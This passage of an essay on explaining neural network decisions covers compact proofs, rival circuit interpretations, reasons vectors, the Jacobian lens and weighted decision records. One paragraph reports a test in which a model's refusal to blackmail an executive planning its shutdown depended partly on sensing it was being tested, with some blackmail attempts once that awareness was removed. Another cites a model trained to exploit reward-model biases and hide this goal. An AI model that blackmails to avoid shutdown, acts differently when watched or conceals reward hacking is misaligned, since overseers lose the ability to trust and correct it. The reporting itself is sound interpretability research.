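The network computes 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, or 1,442,897 scores in all. Nanda and colleagues approximated them with a sum of cosines that has five adjustable coefficients, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for this kind of compression. They say that data have structure if a shorter description can reproduce them. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a swinging pendulum's positions, but no shorter description can replace a list of random numbers.

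A shorter account is not always easier to understand. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but harder to understand. The same explanations can also rank differently depending on how length is measured. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

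An even shorter description of the adding network is "add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". It gives almost exactly the network's answers, but nothing in it corresponds to the angles inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. Their stricter standard, *explanatory faithfulness*, is the degree to which an explanation's intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer for the inputs in question. They cite the rotation account as an example that arguably meets this standard. Some other explanations match less closely at each layer, and when researchers substitute them for part of the network's computation, its performance changes noticeably.

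The computation trace meets this standard perfectly, so explanatory faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation intelligible. A shorter account usually matches the computation less closely. The rotation account, for example, leaves 79 neurons without a good formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right degree of precision depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guarantee a system's behaviour needs a closer match than someone who only wants to steer it.

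A short and faithful explanation may not exist for every network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* for the hope that one does. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence (within some class of complexity), and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Networks might instead rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a person. People may use memory aids and take as long as they need to understand an explanation, but it should still be relatively short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and not depend on the number of inputs.

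They present the principle as a conjecture, give no argument for it, and do not define the class of complexity. The adding network is at most one example that supports the principle. Apparent counterexamples are also hard to assess, since a network can look incomprehensible only because researchers have described it in the wrong terms.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how a different choice of frequencies shortens the account of networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier analyses used frequencies suited to addition and found that the networks used all of them at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. With frequencies suited to multiplication, the description needs only a few, and it shows that the networks convert multiplication into addition.

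Multiplication modulo 7, for example, can be converted into addition because every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. A network that represents each number by its exponent can therefore multiply two numbers just by adding their exponents. Someone who doesn't think of exponents may see no pattern in the network's activations.

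### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A proof that covers every possible input is more useful than a trace, which proves only a single output. Understanding the network can make such a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this shortening to measure how much their explanations contributed. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

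The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each one computes a percentage that the network's accuracy cannot fall below. They measured the length of a proof by counting the arithmetic operations in that computation.

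| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run it only on sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

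Running the network on every sequence requires no understanding of how it works. The proof that needs 34 million operations relies on the way attention combines numbers. If the network is correct on (5, 5, 63, 11), (20, 20, 63, 11) and the other simple sequences that can be formed from the same numbers, it must also be correct on (5, 20, 63, 11). Shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less.

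They guarantee less because they must use the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. Suppose the final score is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 when some condition holds and 0 and 10 when it doesn't. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. A proof that uses the fact that both parts depend on the same condition can guarantee 10. The technique missing from the last row of the table uses facts of this kind, and without it the guarantee falls by about half while the proof stays roughly the same length.

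Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. The guarantee can therefore measure faithfulness, while the length indicates how much checking the explanation saves. They counted the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were correct. Running the network on every input leaves about a billion such numbers. The 2-million-operation proof leaves about 8,000, which is still nearly as many as the network's 8,320 weights.

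Proof length does not directly measure what a person understands. Nobody reads two million operations, and Gross and colleagues say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. People can read the description of attention and copying, but Gross and colleagues already had that. Their main difficulty was noise, the small errors in different parts of the network. These errors largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand. If so, an explanation could describe a network well and still not support a strong guarantee.

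### Larger circuits in language models

Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, published in 2025, trace how a language model arrives at a response. The researchers replaced part of the model with features that people can label, and mapped which features activated which others on the way to the output. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, an intermediate step that the output alone could not have shown. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". However, each graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers reported satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

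Another approach is to train models that are easier to take apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained with most weights set to zero, so each neuron has few connections. For several simple tasks, the researchers cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text about as well. When the researchers removed only the circuit from a model, its performance on the task fell sharply. They could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so here too a closer match required a longer explanation.

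However, most organisations that have to explain a decision will have used a dense model. To explain a dense model, OpenAI's researchers train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. An explanation of the sparse model applies to the dense one only as far as the bridges are accurate. The 16-fold reduction also concerns simple behaviours, while a loan decision may depend on many circuits at once.

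### Several explanations of one network

The tests so far check whether an explanation fits a network, but several incompatible explanations might fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case where this seems to have happened. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to other mathematical operations, and Stander and colleagues later analysed the same task. The two explanations of the same model both appeared valid, but they proposed incompatible mechanisms.

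Méloux and colleagues looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR, so it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An even smaller invented network shows how two explanations of XOR can arise. Its inputs are A and B, and its neurons are n1 = ReLU(A + B) and n2 = ReLU(A + B − 0.5). Its output is 3 × n1 − 4 × n2, and a value of at least 0.5 counts as 1.

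| Inputs A and B | n1 | n2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One explanation is that n1 detects whether at least one input is 1, and n2 detects whether both are. The network then outputs 1 if n1 detects its condition and n2 does not. But the roles can be reversed. If only a value of 2 counts as a detection for n1, it detects whether both inputs are 1, and if 0.5 is enough for n2, it detects whether at least one is. Both explanations fit every row of the table.

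An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a researcher gives the network two zeros and then sets n2 to 0.5. If n2 detects whether at least one input is 1, then a value of 0.5 means yes, while n1's value means no, so the output should become 1. If n2 detects whether both inputs are 1, then 0.5 means no, and the output should stay at 0. The network outputs −2, which counts as 0, so the explanation with the reversed roles is wrong.

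Interventions did not single out one explanation of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical operations. They then took two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. The share of such tests that a match passes is its *interchange intervention accuracy*. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

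As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

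Méloux and colleagues studied very small networks on simple tasks, and they acknowledge that language models may behave differently. But they say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. A more promising option is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit.

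The result also depends on how freely researchers may match an algorithm to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without any restriction the test becomes vacuous. With flexible enough matching, its experiments reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in untrained networks with random weights, so the success must have come from the matching procedure. Most researchers avoid this by assuming that networks represent features linearly, roughly as directions along which activations can be added, but they may miss anything a network represents in a more complicated way.

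Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that there is one correct explanation of a network's behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Trained networks predict new data very well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and still holds under interventions, it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

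This is a reason to think a successful explanation describes something real, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can succeed. In the XOR network, 159 matches had perfect scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter, because it compares activations at every layer, and that many of the 159 matches would fail it. In the two-neuron example, "yes" and "no" are only rough summaries of the values 0, 1 and 2. But the more exactly an explanation has to reproduce such values, the closer it comes to the trace. Insisting on a single explanation may therefore lose much of the compression that made the explanation useful.

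They also accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals, even if the network has only one ur-explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations partly by whether each is simple, predicts new observations, and is hard to alter without making it worse. These criteria could favour one of the XOR explanations, but someone would still have to decide how much each criterion counts.

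### What this costs the people who need an explanation

If two explanations reproduce the network's decision for every possible application, they must agree on whether a lower debt would have brought approval, so a refused applicant who only wants to know what to change may lose very little by getting one rather than the other. The choice matters more if she wants to contest how the lender reached the decision. One explanation might include a step that infers her neighbourhood from other data while the other does not, and the lender could give her the more respectable one. EU law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a good match with the network would not be enough to show that she had received one. She, or a regulator acting for her, would also need to know whether anyone had looked for rival explanations.

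An engineer can tolerate more ambiguity because she can test a repair. Méloux and colleagues note that some researchers defend an explanation because it lets them predict and control the network, even if it may misdescribe the mechanism. That standard is reasonable for many repairs, but if several circuits can do the same task, blocking one may not stop the behaviour. An intervention can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so a repair that works in her tests may depend on a mechanism that played no part in the original fault.

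The main problem for the overseer of an autonomous agent is predicting what it will do. Explanations that match on every input the researchers tried can differ on a new situation, and the agent's own actions may create new situations. The overseer may not have time to run further interventions before the agent acts. Even the correct explanation of the network might not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains a model, whereas the system that acts may also include tools, repeated calls to the model, or several models working together.

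## Explaining a network by the reasons ascribed to it

People explain decisions without knowing anything about neurons. A loan officer who says "I thought she already owed too much, and I didn't want the bank to lose money" cites a belief and an aim, and most listeners would accept that as an answer. If explanations of this kind also work for networks, a lender could explain a network's refusal without first choosing among thousands of possible circuits.

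### Treating a program as an agent

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* is to predict from its material and the laws of physics. The *design stance* is to predict from the functions of its parts, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw instead of calculating the forces on its atoms. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as a rational agent and work out what an agent with its beliefs and desires would do. To predict a chess program's move this way, one assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, ranks the twenty or thirty legal moves, and expects one of the best few. Calculating the flow of electrons would give a more exact prediction but take an enormous amount of work.

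Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this idea to networks that make decisions about people. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it has *intentional structure* and *tracks behaviour*. To do so, it must present the decision as what an agent with certain beliefs and aims would do, and let a reader predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, even for new inputs. It can be incomplete and simplify the computation heavily.

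His main example is a network that estimates whether prisoners up for parole will reoffend. The facts about a prisoner play the role of beliefs about the case, and the generalisations the network learned in training play the role of background beliefs. One generalisation might be that a prisoner over 21 is high-risk if his offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. The network's aim is to assign a risk score. A reader who knows this much can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be rated low-risk. Real systems can be about as predictable. Zerilli cites a finding by Dressel and Farid that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of a risk tool that used 137 variables.

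An explanation of this kind can also show that a decision was unjustified. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a network had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. We could explain one of its classifications by ascribing to it the beliefs that snow indicates a wolf and that the picture had snow in it. Anyone who knows that snow is not a property of wolves can reject the classification without learning more about the network. But the reader has to supply the relevant standard, such as what distinguishes a wolf from a husky, or what counts as fair sentencing or prudent lending.

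Zerilli argues for these conditions partly by comparing networks with the human officials whose jobs they take over. A council that limits the height of buildings need only say that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the limit is necessary. Nobody asks it to publish scans of its members' brains. The human brain is at least as hard to read as a network, so Zerilli sees little sense in demanding a radically different kind of explanation from the network. He asks only that the reasons ascribed to it predict its decisions as well as officials' stated reasons predict theirs.

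The comparison between a network and a council is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can change one input or activation in a network and run the same case again, while a council can't rerun its vote with one belief removed. Ascribed reasons are therefore much easier to check in a network, so it is reasonable to expect more checking, even if the explanation takes the same form.

Zerilli allows exceptions. An engineer who has to repair a malfunction needs to know about the network's design. A reader may also know what a network relied on and still be unable to judge it, because the network has found a correlation that nobody can explain. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss every such finding as a mistake.

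### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson requires a reason to have caused the action it explains, and this applies to ascribed reasons too. In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Someone can have both and still perform the action for a different reason.

Zerilli accepts a similar requirement, that the factors an explanation cites must have been "in fact operative". In his example, a parole officer has an undisclosed association with a prisoner and stands to gain from treating him leniently, so the officer's beliefs about reoffending do not explain his decisions. But Zerilli counts a factor as operative if we could reliably predict the same outcome from it if events were replayed, and a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason.

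Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone from one district and ignores debt. But the lender says the network refuses people who owe more than half a year's income because it "believes" they won't repay. The last 100 applicants were as follows.

| | Owes more than half a year's income | Owes less |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district (refused) | 38 | 2 |
| Lives elsewhere (approved) | 3 | 57 |

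The lender's explanation correctly predicts the network's decision for 38 + 57 = 95 of the 100 applicants. It has intentional structure, and it may well predict the network's decisions better than most loan officers' stated reasons predict their own. But the network would still refuse one of the 38 if she paid off her debt, and it would approve her if she moved out of the district with her debt unchanged.

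Zerilli could reply that an explanation must also predict decisions on unusual inputs, such as an applicant from the district who owes nothing. That seems right, but it makes the second condition much stricter. The explanation must now predict what happens when someone varies the cited factor and holds the others fixed, which is Woodward's test. Predicting decisions on the usual cases is not enough, because debt and district nearly always go together in them.

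Zerilli is more lenient about a similar case. A risk model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race in most datasets, but does not use race itself. He says an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading" but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Someone investigating the effects of discrimination might agree. But a prisoner who asks whether the model used his race would get a false answer and might contest the decision on the wrong grounds.

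Davidson later pointed out that causing the action is not enough either. A climber might want to be rid of the man on his rope and believe that letting go would do it. If the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip, his desire and belief have caused the man's fall, but he did not let go for that reason. An activation in a network can likewise change the output by disrupting the computation, whatever it represents. So to say that a network refused an applicant because of her debt, we should find an activation that correlates with debt and affects the decision, and changing that activation should affect the decision as we would expect a change in debt to.

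### Reasons vectors

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron as a reason for or against believing statements about the input, such as that a picture shows a 3. These are not reasons for acting.

The method starts from a set of sample cases. A neuron's *reasons vector* lists its activations in those cases, and a proposition is the set of cases in which it is true. To measure how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, the method first assigns each case a starting probability, usually the same for all. It then multiplies each probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activation in that case, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes the cases with high activations more probable. The strength of support is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of the proposition have changed. A negative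 strength means that the neuron counts against the proposition.

In the two-neuron lending network, for example, the activation of neuron h2 is the amount by which debt exceeds income, or zero if it doesn't. The example has four applicants, each with a starting probability of 25%.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | h2 | e to the power of h2 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7.39 | 61% |
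| Beth | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2.72 | 22% |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| Dina | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8% |

Ann and Beth owe more than they earn. The probability of "the applicant owes more than she earns" therefore rises from 50% to about 83%, and its odds rise from 1 to about 5.05. Half the natural logarithm of 5.05 is 0.81, so h2 supports the proposition with a strength of 0.81 and the opposite proposition with a strength of −0.81. One neuron can support many propositions to different degrees, which suits networks whose neurons respond to several concepts. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up the neurons' vectors.

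The calculation alone doesn't show that the network uses the proposition the neuron supports. If Ann and Carla rent their homes, h2 supports "the applicant rents" with a strength of 0.41, although the network has no information about housing. If the renters were Ann and Beth, the strength would be 0.81, because "rents" and "owes more than she earns" would be true of the same applicants in this sample. A larger and more varied sample would distinguish the two propositions, but the strength would still measure only a proposition's association with the neuron's activity.

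Hornischer and Leitgeb treat the strengths as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the network. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy and computed strengths from 1,024 images. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one late layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different answer. Making the network give a particular wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits when they did the same to the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit.

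The harder test provides better evidence. Many kinds of damage could make a network give a wrong answer, much as the climber's nerves loosen his grip, but damage alone is unlikely to produce one chosen digit so often.

Hornischer and Leitgeb also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten activations in the last layer, five that most strongly supported the model's answer and five that most strongly opposed it, reversed about 98% of its correct answers. This is again the easier kind of test, because there are only two possible answers. However, similar interventions also made the model's own writing about the film *Titanic* noticeably more positive or more negative, which suggests that the neurons do represent sentiment. They leave larger models and harder tasks to future work.

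### Beliefs and goals

A reasons vector could at best show that a lender's network has evidence of heavy debt, but not what the network aims at. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need both. A belief, a desire or a degree of confidence is a *propositional attitude*, meaning an attitude to a proposition such as "it is hot outside". *Propositional interpretability* explains a system by its propositional attitudes.

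Explaining a network by its reasons takes more than finding the concepts in it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the complete proposition, we may not know whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. If a system represents that a bank often denies loans to members of some group, that difference would matter a great deal to a regulator.

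Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which one system examines another and lists its attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, the judgement (with 80% confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He also proposes *reason logging*, which would link an attitude to a later one wherever the earlier played a substantial role in forming it. Davidson's requirement makes these links essential, because a log that listed an applicant's debt and her district without them would not show which one led to the refusal.

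Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that tested what information a network's activations carried and how the network used it. They trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This is fairly good evidence of something like a belief about the board.

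But current methods fall well short of a thought log, and Chalmers expects the work of developing one to take decades. A probe tests one statement chosen in advance, and training it requires cases where the truth is already known. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals. What looks like a belief can also be fragile. After Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower.

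### Words that a model is ready to say

A more recent result is a step towards a log for language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they computed a direction in the activations. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token at that point or later. Checking which directions are strongest at a given point gives a short list of words. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the matrix of derivatives it uses.

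One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as expected in 54% of trials on the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

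In another experiment, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and a request for a single letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and the model chose A or B accordingly. Swapping these representations between the two prompts reversed both choices. This comes close to meeting Davidson's requirement, because the representation caused the choice and its content fits the direction of the change.

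The lens can also show a word that plays no part in the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in each of these tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and it changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word's appearance in the lens therefore doesn't establish that it is a reason for the output, and each word has to be tested with its own intervention.

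In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in most of these runs, often on ethical grounds, but its original restraint depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Explaining that restraint by ethical principles alone would leave out one of its causes.

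This result also limits Zerilli's assumption that machine learning systems have no ulterior motives, so we can safely take a system's aim to be the task it performs. The assumption still seems reasonable for the networks he was writing about, which classify or score, but it is not safe for language models. Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit biases in the models that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the lens even when the question had nothing to do with either.

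Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the contents it picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. They also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using these representations. Another limitation follows from Chalmers's distinction. In the blackmail test, the lens showed the words "leverage" and "threat" but not who was threatening whom, or whether the model intended the threat or merely recognised it.

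The title of the work refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its content widely available for speech and reasoning. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the findings were still changing during the exchange, partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and an explanation of a decision doesn't depend on whether they do.

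### Regularities or real reasons

A sceptic can object that all these ascriptions only describe regularities. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, but it has no reason for turning on the heating. On this view, saying that a network "believes" an applicant won't repay adds nothing to saying that it refuses applicants of a certain kind.

Zerilli says that something can play the same role in interpreting a machine that a belief plays in interpreting a person, but he does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. The ascription might correspond to a real state inside the network, as Jerry Fodor would require, or only to a pattern, as Dennett holds. Zerilli thinks that, for judging a decision, it matters only whether the ascription makes the system easier to predict.

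Chalmers proposes a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind, so that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He thinks the question of which systems *really* have beliefs is at least partly about words. He also denies that an account of a system's algorithm makes ascribing attitudes to it redundant. Such an account may predict the system's actions better, but people may be unable to follow it, and it would not explain why the system took them.

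These replies deal with the claim that only a creature with a mind can be explained in this way, but they don't help with the lender whose network refused everyone from one district. The debt explanation and the district explanation both described a regularity in the network's decisions, but only one described what produced the refusals. To find out which, someone has to vary the debt and the district separately, but doesn't have to decide whether the network has beliefs.

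In Scanlon's sense, a reason counts in favour of an action. The sceptic is still right that a network can respond to debt without being able to consider whether debt ought to count. An applicant can ask a loan officer that question, and she may change her mind. If a network made the decision, the applicant has to ask the lender who chose to use it.

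## A record of options, constraints and criteria, and the choice it yields

An applicant needs to know which factors the lender considers, and how heavily it weighs each one, before she can argue about whether debt should be one of them. A decision record contains this information.

### The parts of a record

Formally, a record consists of:

- a finite set of options
- constraints, each of which an option either passes or fails
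- criteria numbered 1 to m, with a score sj(o) for each option o on each criterion j
- a positive weight wj for each criterion, with the weights adding up to 1
- a rule that selects, from the options that pass every constraint, the one with the highest total S(o) = w1 × s1(o) + … + wm × sm(o)

A complete rule also covers ties and cases where no option passes, for example by sending the choice to a person. A weight here is the importance of a named criterion, unlike the weights inside a network.

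A good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another, but nothing makes up for a failed constraint. Whoever sets up the record therefore has to decide whether to treat each consideration as a constraint or a criterion. A lender could treat missed payments as a constraint and refuse everyone who has missed more than three, or as a criterion and lower an applicant's score for each one.

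### Three delivery offers

In this invented example, a company's software agent has to arrange a delivery and receives three offers. The budget is 500 dollars. Speed has a weight of 0.6 and low emissions a weight of 0.4. Higher scores are better on both.

| Offer | Cost | Within budget? | Speed | Low emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | no | 9 | 6 | would be 5.4 + 2.4 = 7.8 |
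| B | 450 | yes | 6 | 7 | 3.6 + 2.8 = 6.4 |
| C | 300 | yes | 4 | 9 | 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0 |

The rule selects B, and the explanation depends on which alternative a manager asks about. If she asks why the agent didn't choose A, the answer is the budget. Without that limit, A would have won with a score of 7.8. If she asks why the agent didn't choose C, the answer is that B's total is 0.4 higher, and the budget is irrelevant. B scores two points more than C on speed, which adds 1.2 to its total, and two points less on emissions, which subtracts 0.8.

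The record also shows how the choice depends on the budget. If everything else stays the same, the agent would choose A with a budget of 620 or more, B with a budget from 450 up to just under 620, and C with a budget from 300 up to just under 450. Below 300, no offer would pass.

We can do the same for the weights. If speed has weight w and emissions 1 − w, B's total is 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w, and C's is 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w. The totals are equal when w is 0.5, and C wins when w is lower. With the original weights, C would also beat B if it scored 5 on speed instead of 4, because its total would be 6.6.

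A comparison between two options is more informative than either option's total. Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, describes weighted sums as traceable, because anyone can redo the calculation and see what each criterion contributes. But a score such as "0.7 on price" is not interpretable alone, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If the company added 10 to every speed score, B would total 12.4 and C would total 12, but B would still lead by 0.4.

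What the weights mean also depends on the scales. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, two points of speed count as much as three points of low emissions. If someone started scoring speed out of 100 but kept the same weights, speed would decide almost every delivery. A manager who wants to know whether 0.6 is reasonable has to ask what a point stands for, such as a day's delay or a tonne of carbon dioxide.

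### From design diagrams to rules

The practice of recording rejected options comes from design. In *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) credit Horst Rittel with first advocating, in 1972, that designers systematically document their reasoning. Rittel thought that design problems were open-ended and controversial, and that no objective criteria could settle disagreements about them. The documentation was therefore a network of issues, with the answers designers had selected and rejected.

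In 1991, Allan MacLean and colleagues published a notation called *Questions, Options and Criteria* (QOC). Designers write down a question, the possible answers to it, and the criteria for choosing among them. According to AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, a summary of the article, the notation also needs assessments, which are lines between options and criteria, solid for positive assessments and dashed for negative ones. In a diagram of the delivery, offer C would have a solid line to low emissions and a dashed line to speed. The diagram would show a trade-off between B and C, but without weights or a rule, the designers would still have to decide which is better.

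Even so, a diagram of this kind preserves the thinking behind a design. Naver Labs Europe's *Design Space Analysis* points out that the finished product embodies its designers' decisions but none of that thinking. If someone later finds an apparently better option, the diagram shows whether the designers rejected it or never thought of it, as the University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* notes. The delivery record, for instance, shows that A was too expensive and that nobody asked for an offer by rail.

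According to Naver Labs Europe, attempts to keep such records typically fail because people spend too much time producing or searching them. Some groups kept videos of their key design meetings but couldn't find what they needed in a reasonable time, and much of the real work happened outside the meetings. Fischer and colleagues add that accounting for all the reasoning would take too many resources away from designing.

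MacLean and colleagues saw QOC as a condensed version of a discussion, which designers could write after some reflection, rather than a transcript. Condensing the discussion makes a diagram easier to follow, but the diagram can then present a good argument for a design without showing how the designers arrived at it.

In other systems, the record itself produces the evaluation. *Knowledge-Based Explanation in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Bohanec and Rajkovič, 1993) describes one such system, DECMAK. The criteria in DECMAK form a tree, and if-then rules determine the value of each higher criterion from the ones below it. The values are usually words such as "acceptable" and "good". In a project to choose computers for Slovenian schools, the quality of the monitor and the keyboard determined "basic communication", which helped determine hardware quality. If the monitor was unacceptable,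 basic communication was unacceptable too, however good the keyboard. Such a rule works like a constraint inside the tree, whereas a weighted sum might let a good keyboard compensate for the monitor.

DECMAK can explain a bad result by following the tree downwards. One computer's hardware was unacceptable partly because its monitor made its basic communication unacceptable. DECMAK can also search for the smallest changes that would alter a result. With an acceptable monitor and a good keyboard, basic communication is acceptable. To make it good, the school would need a good monitor, but the keyboard would then only have to be acceptable.

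Bohanec and Rajkovič report about 40 practical applications, including one that evaluated more than 2,000 nursery school applications. Usually some results disagreed with what the decision makers expected. The decision makers then had to find out whether a rule was wrong, someone had described an option badly, they had overlooked a criterion, or their expectations were mistaken. They rarely looked at the list of rules that had produced a result, probably because they had usually written the rules themselves and learned little from seeing them again.

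Someone who had not written the rules might learn more from the list, but she could not learn from it why those rules were chosen. Bohanec and Rajkovič treat the rules as basic facts that only the person who defined them can meaningfully explain. A lender's record could show an applicant that debt has a weight of 0.4, for example, but she would have to ask the lender why.

### Language models that fill in the scheme

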